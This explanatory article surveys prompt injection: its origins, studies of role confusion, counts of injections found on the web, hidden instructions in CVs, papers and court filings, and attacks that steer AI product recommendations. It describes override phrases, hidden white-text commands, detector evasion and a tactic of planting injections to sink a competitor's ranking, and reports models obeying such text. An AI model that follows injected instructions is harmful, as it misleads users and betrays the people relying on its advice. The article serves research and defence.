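# Prompt injection that biases AI assistants' advice or gets past security controls

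## What prompt injection is and why assistants obey it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, an AI system that reads text and continues it. The attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to instruct it. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV for the recruiter's screening software to follow. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* treats the attack as a form of social engineering in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips instructions into their conversation. The usual target is an AI assistant, which answers a user and may also search the web, read files, remember things or act on the user's behalf.

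The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The name caught on that September, when the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described a demonstration by Riley Goodside in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2025) later credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it four months before Willison's 2022 post.

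### What the model receives

An assistant's answer depends on its context, which is all the text the model reads before answering. The context includes the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's job and manners, followed by the user's request. If the assistant has a lasting memory, the software adds notes from earlier conversations. If it can search, the software runs a query and adds the pages it finds. The software also adds results from other tools, such as an email account or a calendar. Fetching documents so that a model can answer from them is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, describes RAG as a simple trick of finding relevant fragments, joining them to the user's question and sending it all to the model.

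A model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers called role tags show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool. Model developers train their models to rank these roles. OpenAI calls its ranking the Chain of Command and gives every instruction an authority level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the order from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user and tool. OpenAI's rules also require a model, by default, to treat any instruction inside quoted text or a tool's output as information rather than as a command.

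Instructions and data are nominally separate, but nothing in the model enforces the separation. The model processes a web page wrapped in a tool tag through the same computation as the developer's instructions. The tag only changes how likely different continuations are.

An assistant can obey stray instructions even when there is no attacker. In 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it about the meaning of life. It replied in the character of a witty gerbil. Willison explains that the program's release notes included a sample request for a model to play a gerbil, and that the search step, which always returns the nearest match however poor, had pasted that sample into the context. According to *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), failures in real use often begin with similar harmless leftovers, such as to-do notes and formatting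 hints.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a poorly written program builds its queries by joining a visitor's input to its own text. If the program is looking up a username, a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by a command. The quotation mark ends the username early, and the database runs the command.

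Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They write the query with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and pass the username separately, so the database cannot run anything the username contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data. However, one OpenAI model already had separate slots, and injections in its data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the models of the time.

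In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix, which may never exist for prompt injection. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, and parameterised queries work by keeping the two separate. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and labels around the data all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

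David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into misusing them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do, or to drop the project if they cannot accept the remaining risk. David C also worries that generative AI will repeat the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had spread through the web largely without protection.

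The argument is convincing as a claim about guarantees but too strong as a description of how models behave, because training does teach them to give less weight to instructions in tool output. By 2026 many simple injections failed, including all 720 attempts in a test of coding assistants commissioned by the AI company Anthropic. Willison (2026) reported that result with some scepticism in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. It is less clear what models have learned when they resist.

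### How a model tells who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the answer in models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that activity which tag a token was in. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

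The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The probe rated those passages 85% likely to be reasoning with the correct tags in place, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrongly placed inside the user's tags. The same thing happened with users' requests. Across four models, text in the style of a user still registered as user text at 76–88% after the researchers moved it inside a tool tag. The models were identifying text by how it sounded, and the tags hardly affected the result.

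Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to send a private file to a stranger while it summarised a web page, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as the user's words to 70% where it registered most. They conclude that models which score well on standard tests have mostly memorised what known attacks look like, and do not really recognise where a text came from. This is compatible with a finding by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, that models specially trained against injection also reject harmless requests that merely resemble attacks.

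The probes covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, well short of the largest in use. They also show only that information is present in a model, not that the model acts on it. The steady rise from 2% to 70% makes it plausible that the models do act on it, but changing the words around a command may change more than its apparent source.

### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and content pollution

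In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the assistant. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to anyone who mentioned remote work. Users overrode the developer's instructions by tweeting new ones at the bot, and Willison records that one user got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

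Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content that the assistant reads, and the user may be its victim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in a page, and Bing Chat followed them, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. The CV with a hidden sentence for the recruiter's software is the same attack. A few cases fall between direct and indirect injection, such as when a user pastes text from a website into a chat without knowing that it contains a stranger's instruction.

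A jailbreak is a user's own attempt, with no third party involved, to make a model break its rules, for instance by putting a request for a weapon recipe inside a bedtime story. Willison insists on distinguishing jailbreaks from prompt injection, because a product that blocks such stories may still let through an email that politely asks an assistant to forward sales figures. But usage is not settled, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user disguises their text as something with more authority.

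Content pollution is false but ordinary-looking text that contains no instructions, such as a page announcing that a kettle has won a safety award that does not exist. An assistant retrieves the page and treats the claim as true. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) distinguishes instructions hidden in a page's code from pages generated to rank well and mislead, and *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) examines how polluted pages affect AI recommendations. The distinction matters for defence because even a model that never mistook data for an instruction would still be misled by the fake award, since it would be correctly using the page as information.

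### Changing the advice, or getting past a security control

Attackers use prompt injection for many purposes, including stealing private data. Changing what an assistant recommends and getting past a security control deserve separate treatment.

Greshake and colleagues recognised that an attacker can target the task an assistant is already doing instead of giving it a new one. They got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly. In another demonstration, they gave it a biography of a liberal or a conservative and told it to agree with such a person. The instruction named no political topic, yet Bing Chat's answers often leaned towards that person's politics across a range of topics. They also describe attacks that hide particular sources from the user.

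The security control may be the assistant's own safeguards or a separate AI system that scans text for danger. A scanner has to read the text it judges, so the author of that text can try to give it instructions. Willison describes an early example from Marco Buono, who wrote a prompt telling a model to act as an injection detector. When Buono gave it a log containing an obvious injection and a remark asking the detector to report nothing, it reported nothing.

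Biased advice is harder to notice than a hijacked action, though it seems less damaging in a single case. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025, in a post that Willison quotes, that an attacker's goal might be "as simple as trying to bias the agent's opinion while shopping" or as serious as leaking private data. A hijacked action leaves traces, perhaps an email in the sent folder or an odd upload in a log, and David C recommends watching for them. But a user who asks for a kettle and gets a biased recommendation sees a relevant answer, with reasons, that an honest assistant might have given.

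The assistant may even make the bias look better supported than it is. Greshake and colleagues found that the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence supporting the planted claim, or showed the user only some of its sources. They expected its confident tone and apparent impartiality to mislead people, especially when answers are hard to check, as with long documents or a foreign language.

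### Three kettles, and how to measure an attack

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to buy a steel, glass or cheap plastic kettle. The assistant searches, and its software pastes three product pages into the context below the developer's instructions and the user's question. The plastic kettle's specifications include a line asking AI readers to rank it first. If the model treats that line as information, it can ignore it or tell the user what the seller tried to do. If it follows the line as an instruction, it ranks the plastic kettle first and justifies the choice with reasons that may all be true, such as that the kettle is light, cheap and quick to boil.

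That single answer doesn't show whether the line had any effect, because the plastic kettle might have won anyway. To find out, a tester asks the question many times, with and without the line. In an invented example, the plastic kettle wins 30 of 100 runs without the line and 75 of 100 with it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, is 75%. The baseline, which is how often the same output appears with no attack, is 30%, so the line added 45 percentage points. If the line never made the kettle lose a run it would have won, it changed the result in 45 of the 70 runs the kettle would have lost, or about 64%.

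The runs without the line must use the same page with only that line removed. If the tester removes the whole page, the comparison also includes the effect of the seller's ordinary sales copy, including any false claims in it.

An assistant summarising a web page does not normally send private files to strangers, so the baseline for a hijacked action is close to zero and the success rate needs no correction. In a separate file-theft test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except a small open one, where they succeeded in 26%. A stronger attack succeeded in 56–70% of attempts on all the models. (Their phrase "near-zero baselines" refers to the success of plain harmful requests and older jailbreaks.) For advice the baseline can be large, and a success rate is hard to interpret without it.

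The attack also depends on whether the assistant finds the page. *SearchInject* (2026) separately measures whether the attacker's page reaches the context and whether the model then visibly carries out the injected task. If a search for kettles brings up the plastic kettle's page one time in five, the 45 points shrink to 9 across all the shoppers who ask. A test that pastes the page in by hand skips this step and will overstate how much the seller would gain.

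## Who hides instructions for AI systems, where, and how often

People do write lines like the invented kettle seller's into real web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, each usually one website) and found thousands of such lines. Sellers had written few of them. Most came from website owners who apparently wanted to confuse, repel or expose the programs that copy their pages.

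### Counting injections on the web

The researchers assembled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different ways of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl can miss servers that no other page links to, so they also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet addresses directly.

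Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections, so a matching phrase is weak evidence. Two reviewers checked 31,206 matches by grouping similar ones and opening representative pages in a browser. They kept only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine, which left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Only 43% of the matches in Common Crawl were confirmed, and most of the matches there came from people writing about injection. The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before a page, reasoning that such phrases have no normal use there.

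Common Crawl alone gives a fairer idea of how common injections are than the total of 15,387, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan specifically for pages containing the phrases. In Common Crawl, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th, although job boards and shops had raised rates even near the top of the ranking. Injections also tend to persist. Of the Internet Archive's copies of the affected pages, 93% of those from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 66% of those from a year earlier.

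People mostly reuse the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates by shared wording, and 54 of those templates covered 95% of cases. The most common, a demand for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times across 373 hosts, which suggests that site owners copy it from one another. Other templates are common only because one owner pasted a line across a whole site. For example, a request for a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

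### What the instructions are for

The researchers then labelled each group of similar injections by its apparent purpose. An injection could have more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense instead of doing the task |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not copy this text or train on it |
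| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Put a certain word in the reply, which shows that an AI wrote it |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task, for no evident reason |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise or cite this page, product or person |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal passwords or the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two are hard to tell apart. One of their examples of content protection asks for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. A blogger who asks a scraper to print one word five million times is probably also defending the blog. A smaller group of 157 injections is more destructive, with commands to delete files or databases in case the reader is a program that can run them.

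In Common Crawl, site operators wrote 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% came from people posting on someone else's platform, for instance in a job advert or marketplace listing, and under 2% came from ordinary users in places such as comment sections. The search found few injections planted by strangers on sites that others trust, although much of the worry about prompt injection concerns such cases.

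Reputation manipulation is the category closest to biased advice, and it makes up about a tenth of the collection. It includes 1,040 injections promoting content or products, on 35 hosts, and 502 demanding positive reviews, on 85 hosts. Another 542 tell the model to cite the page as an authority, and all but one of these seem to come from a single website repeating one template. Without that site, the category would shrink by more than a third. Explicit attempts to steer an assistant's recommendations therefore come from a small number of sites in this collection.

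### Hidden from people, and sometimes from the model

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Just over half of all injections were in headers, mostly under made-up field names addressed to AI systems. In January 2026, the researchers loaded the pages that had an injection in their main content to check whether a visitor would see it. Of the injections still present, 2,703 were invisible, often because the text matched its background or something covered it, and 236 were visible.

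Instructions hidden in some parts of a web page may never reach the AI assistant. Software that fetches pages for an assistant may first reduce them to readable text, which normally removes headers and code comments. White text on a white background remains, because the software discards the colour and keeps the words.

### How often models obey

To measure the effect, Khodayari and colleagues randomly picked 100 different injections, each with a real page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read every answer. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%).

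| What the model received | Followed the injection | Trial failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models of up to 8 billion parameters complied with 8% of injections in plain text, the highest figure. Larger open models and the two closed ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, complied with 2.4–3.4% of them.

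Khodayari and colleagues think that structure helps because it shows which text is hidden. The page's code shows that a sentence sits inside a comment or an element set not to display, which gives a model good reason to doubt that it belongs to the article. In plain text, the same sentence appears among the ordinary paragraphs. This explanation is plausible, though a little surprising given Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags hardly affect how models classify text. Perhaps markup helps more because it describes the particular sentence, whereas a role tag covers a whole block.

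Failed trials cannot account for most of the difference. Many trials failed because the page code was too long for the model's context, but leaving them out raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%. A more serious problem is that a snapshot of the displayed page may leave out hidden text, in which case the model never received the injection. If some of the 100 injections were in headers or comments, the plain text would have left them out too, and the 3.9% figure would understate how often models obey the injections they receive.

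Closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, and the smallest models did so in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

The test is less informative about biased advice than about disruption, because a reviewer can easily spot random numbers where a summary should be, but slight favouritism towards a product would be hard to notice without a baseline.

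### What a search for phrases must miss

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its task, and they conclude that attackers replace instructions directly instead of using subtle persuasion. But the 3,963 phrases they searched for were largely of that kind, so the search might miss a product page that politely asks AI readers to rank a kettle first. It would also miss content pollution, which contains no instructions.

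The researchers call their count a lower bound and acknowledge most of the gaps. The search could miss injections that are in other languages, in images or in disguised spelling, and those that a site shows only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Common Crawl also has little content that requires a login. A crawl of web pages does not cover hidden text in phishing emails, and a phrase search could easily overlook instructions in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

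### Other reports from the field

Google published a similar survey, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. Its researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for typical phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and reviewed the results by hand. They too found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never stops loading. Some instructions were helpful, such as a request that AI summaries include certain context. The few attempts at theft or destruction looked like experiments by individual site owners and used none of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

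Google also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Other accounts often repeat that figure, but Google gives no counts with it. If the number of pages was small, a 32% rise may be only a handful of new ones.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more harmful aims in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. It found that 14.2% of injections were meant to destroy data and 9.5% to get harmful content past AI moderation, while the largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to produce irrelevant output. It classed 37.8% as visible text, whereas under 2% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were in plain view. The most likely reason for these differences is that Unit 42 used its own monitoring data, which probably leans towards malicious sites. A closer comparison is impossible because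 Unit 42 gives percentages without totals.

Its individual cases are more informative than its percentages, because several involve money. A site impersonating a betting company had a footer recommending it as the only trustworthy source. The page of a spa in Costa Rica contained instructions for models to write only praise. A fraudulent advert for "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler. One ran a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both sets of attackers first pushed their pages up the search results, so they had considered whether an assistant would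 find them.

### Job applicants

A website owner usually does not know which AI system, if any, will read a page, but a job applicant can make a better guess and has more to gain from influencing a single reader. The law firm Alston & Bird describes hidden commands in CVs as routine, but gives no figures. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections promoting a job candidate, but this count is a poor measure of how common the practice is because most CVs are not on the public web.

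The best evidence comes from real CVs on the job site Indeed. Akdemir and Levy (2025) print examples in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*. In every example, the applicant used tiny white type. Most of the applicants told the AI to forget its instructions and describe the candidate as an excellent match.

The job site Indeed was considering a language model for scoring CVs against each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (the strongest evidence). Akdemir and Levy used 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 criteria in total. They had the model score the original CVs, then score them again with an injection inserted three times under an official-sounding heading. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of zeros.

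They ran this test with ten injection texts on five OpenAI models, each in 24 settings that combined 12 ways of arranging and guarding the prompt with two answer formats. The attack succeeded in 317 of the 1,200 experiments, or 26%.

| Model | Success across all settings | Best-defended setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
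| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.8% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini's results ranged from complete failure to apparent immunity, depending on how the developer set up the prompt. The best setup put the CV in the user's message, inside tags that marked it as untrusted, with a warning before and after it that the applicant was trying to manipulate the result. Across all five models, this setup cut the attack's success rate to 4%, compared with 30–54% without the warning. The warning was false for the clean CVs, but this caused trouble only with o4-mini, which sometimes refused to answer.

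The success rate also depended on the injected text. A claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate worked best, succeeding in 47% of experiments, while an appeal on behalf of a children's charity succeeded in 8%. The text most like those in real CVs, a blunt order to ignore all instructions, succeeded in 17%, so the overall rate of 26% probably overstates how often the average applicant's injection would work.

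Akdemir and Levy call the best results 100% robustness, which is too strong. They applied a strict correction for the number of comparisons. If the correction covered all 1,200 comparisons, with about a third of scores starting at zero, an injection would have had to cut that share by roughly 11 percentage points to count as a success. A smaller effect would count as a failed attack but could still move an applicant up a shortlist. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

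Akdemir and Levy would rather make the injection fail than punish the applicant, who may be desperate or may have used a CV-writing tool that added the text without permission. They consider instructions unethical if they are hidden from human readers or try to impose the applicant's preferences on the system. They would accept an open request for a fair reading.

Khodayari and colleagues found that some employers also hide instructions in job adverts, telling any AI that writes an application to include a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it.

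### Authors of scientific papers

In June 2025 readers found hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, often before peer review. The instructions were meant for chatbots that reviewers might use to assess the papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts them by type. Ten of the papers it lists contained only an instruction to give a positive review, and seven of those used identical wording. Three had instructions to recommend acceptance, and three more included an outline of strengths for the review to praise.

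*Publish to Perish* (2025), by Collu and colleagues, includes a simple test of one of these instructions, which asked for a positive review with no negatives. The model listed negatives anyway. Its review was positive, but the review it wrote without the instruction was also positive and gave a very high rating. An author who tested the instruction and got a glowing review could easily have concluded that it worked.

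More carefully written instructions work better. According to the literature review in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.* (2025), Collu and colleagues wrote some that reliably changed a review's tone, stopped the model from producing a useful review, or inserted a marker showing that a model had written it. Honest authors can use such a marker to expose a reviewer who has not read the paper. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had several models review 1,000 papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference, with and without an injection, and concluded that the risk of manipulation was high.

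Keuper notes that most conferences and journals treat pasting in an AI-written review as scientific misconduct, so a hidden instruction often works only if the reviewer is also cheating. But the ban is hard to enforce, and some venues, including ICLR, have begun experimenting with AI-assisted reviewing. At those venues, a hidden instruction could mislead a reviewer who is following the rules.

Hidden text is fairly easy to look for. PhantomLint, a detector discussed in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It.*, runs character recognition on an image of each page and compares the result with the text stored in the file. Words that appear only in the stored text are suspect. The method depends on accurate character recognition and could be expensive for a large conference.

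### Litigants and lawyers

Courts have been quicker to punish hidden instructions. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion containing instructions in white, 3-point type. The instructions were for any AI model reading the motion to agree with it and to help reverse a court clerk's refusal of an earlier request. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reviewing the documents on paper.

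The judge ordered Elliott to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that Elliott's next filings contained more hidden text, this time jokes and a link to a video. At the hearing, Elliott described the original instructions as an audit to find out whether software was deciding the motions.

The attack could not have worked, because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. In *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 404 Media reports that it gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one attempt with one assistant, and a weak motion might have lost anyway.

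On 6 August Spader found that Elliott had broken the rule that every filing must be made in good faith. Bush and Gray say the ruling appears to be the first US decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a US court. Elliott paid no fine and the case continues, but Elliott must now file every document on paper at the clerk's office. Spader wrote that the attempt's failure did not excuse it, and compared the attempt to secretly contacting a juror. In Spader's view, a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Spader did not object to AI itself, and had used Gemini to translate a foreign ruling for the decision.

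Elliott told 404 Media that the instruction could do no harm because nobody would discover the text if the court had no AI reviewer, and the audit would have succeeded if it had one. The wording undermines that defence because it asked for a favourable result, when an audit needed only a harmless marker of the kind that employers put in job adverts.

Two Brazilian cases involved courts that did use AI. In the first, lawyers hid white text telling the court's system to review their petition without challenging it, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the system flagged the text and the court fined the lawyers $16,000. In the second, a labour court in Bahia fined a lawyer after its AI tool, Galileu, detected a hidden instruction, according to the OECD's AI-generated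 summary, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). These cases show that detection can work, but a successful injection would be much less likely to reach the news.

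## Steering product recommendations through retrieved web pages

A seller who wants AI assistants to recommend a kettle first has to get a search engine to return their page, whereas a litigant or job applicant submits a document directly to the system they hope to influence.

### From a question to a recommendation

When a user asks which kettle to buy, the assistant turns the question into a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The assistant puts the highest-ranked pages, or short extracts from them, into the model's context, and the model bases its recommendation on them.

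An outsider can write some of the web pages an assistant retrieves, but cannot change the user's question or the model. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen collected ten search results for each of 225 shopping questions in Chinese and sorted the results by who can publish on each site. Editorial pages belong to licensed media and brands. Only sellers can write commercial pages, such as marketplace listings. Anyone with an account can post on user-generated pages, which include forums, question-and-answer sites and blogs.

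| Place in the search results | User-generated | Editorial | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52.4% | 19.1% | 28.4% |
| 2nd | 25.3% | 20.9% | 53.8% |
| 3rd | 23.6% | 26.2% | 50.2% |
| 4th to 10th | 18.7% | 20.0% | 61.3% |

More than half the time, the top result was a page that any member of the public could contribute to, and 74% of the questions had at least one such page in the top three. The true shares may be higher, because Luo and Chen counted unclassified sites as commercial. A forum post benefits from the forum's standing with search engines even if a stranger wrote it, so a seller does not need a reputable website of its own.

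Businesses have long used search engine optimization (SEO) to make their pages rank well in search engines. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the equivalent for AI answers. The term first meant harmless editing, but it now also covers mass-produced fake reviews.

Publishing a page does not guarantee that an assistant will use it. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The invented concept was probably easy to find because it had no competing pages, whereas a page about a kettle competes with thousands of others.

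### First measurements on live search assistants

The 2023 demonstrations on Bing Chat required the victim to open the attacker's page. Two studies from 2024 measured how much an injection helps a page that competes with other sellers' pages.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave models the manufacturers' pages for eight rival products at a time, in 50 product categories. The product a model named first scored 8, and the one it named last scored 1. Without any attack, the brand name, the text of the page and the page's position in the context all affected the score, and products whose pages came earlier scored higher.

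The researchers then tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each category, using a second language model to write and refine the injections. On GPT-4 Turbo, the average score rose by 5.0 points, or 83% of the possible gain. On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose by only 58% of the possible gain, so the more capable model was easier to manipulate. The researchers also put pages with the GPT-4 Turbo injections on their own server and sent the links to an online model from Perplexity, an AI search company. The products still rose by almost three places. Because the researchers supplied the links, this result applies only to pages that have already reached the model.

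For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) advertised invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) to recommend one from that site. An injection made a camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as a comparable rival. Bing had always recommended both cameras before the attack, so the difference came entirely from it recommending the rival less often. In a test against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, an injection raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones.

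Sellers who copy one another's attacks can all end up worse off. When four products competed, each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Nestaas and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained attacks.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a similar trap with persuasive marketing language for skincare products. Their measure of a brand's gain from using this language fell from 0.802 to 0.007 when every brand used it, and brands that didn't use it received no recommendations. Sellers therefore have a reason to use it even when they gain almost nothing.

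Nestaas and colleagues also found that some attacks on search assistants worked without an explicit instruction. Sometimes it was enough to address the assistant by name and praise the product. They concluded that a defence that stops prompt injection might not stop this kind of manipulation.

### When an injection hurts the product it promotes

An injection can also backfire. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) asked models to rank wireless earbuds from nine brands using 40 Korean-language documents. The target was a pair from Edifier, a brand with good specifications but little name recognition. Paeng altered one of the four documents about Edifier and measured how often the models ranked the target in the top two.

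Paeng tested three kinds of alteration. The first added only an injection, which made the document about 10% longer. The second added only persuasion: an emotional story, claims that the product was the latest, and a ranking by a self-declared expert. The third combined the two, added a sensational opening, and was three times as long as the original.

| Model | Original document | Persuasion only | Injection only | Combined |
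|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The injection alone more than doubled the target's rate on GPT-4o-mini but cut it from 54% to 8% on Opus.

The fall apparently happened because Opus penalized the whole brand for the injection, rather than just discarding the altered document. To test this, Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand's earbuds, which neither Opus nor Sonnet ever placed in the top two. With three clean Edifier documents left, Opus chose the target in 28% of answers. If Opus had only discarded the document with the injection, its rate in the combined condition should have stayed near 28%, because the other three documents were the same. It was 0%.

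That comparison mixes the injection with the other changes, but Opus's rate was also well below 28% with the injection alone, at 8%. Sonnet's rate, by contrast, was 8% both with the document removed and with the injection alone, as expected if it ignored the suspect document and judged the others normally. The evidence for a penalty on the whole brand therefore comes mainly from Opus. The penalty did not extend to other brands. When Paeng put the injection in a document about Apple's earbuds, Edifier's rate barely changed.

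Paeng suspects that the injection made Claude choose the target less often because of safety training, in particular Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training Claude to follow written principles. The experiment cannot confirm this. Haiku belongs to the same family but showed no fall from the injection, so a model's size may matter. Claude and GPT models also differ in much more than one training method. Being newer doesn't by itself explain the difference, since GPT-5.4 chose the target far more often (82%, up from 24%) when the document had both an injection and extra length. Paeng did not test the newer GPT models with the injection alone. Length probably didn't cause the fall in Claude, because Opus and Sonnet both chose the target slightly more often when a clean document was three times as long. Paeng also concedes that the models may be reacting to surface keywords.

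Whatever the cause, an attacker might exploit this behavior against a competitor by planting an injection that appears to promote the competitor's earbuds, perhaps in a forum review. The assistant would then drop the competitor from its list. The competitor would find nothing wrong on its own pages, and the user would notice nothing either, since Claude never refused to answer and filled the places with other brands' earbuds, most often Apple's AirPods.

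Paeng describes this as a technical possibility. In practice, the attacker needs a page about the rival that the assistant will retrieve, and has to know which model will read it, because the same text would promote the rival on GPT-4o-mini. Paeng pasted all 40 documents into the context, so the experiment did not test whether a search would find the planted one.

Instructions to the models partly reversed the effect. A warning about injections raised Opus's rate from 8% to 20% but left Sonnet's at 6%. Telling the models to judge earbuds by listed features such as battery life worked better, raising the rates to 36% for Opus and 22% for Sonnet, though neither returned to its original rate.

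### False pages that give no instructions

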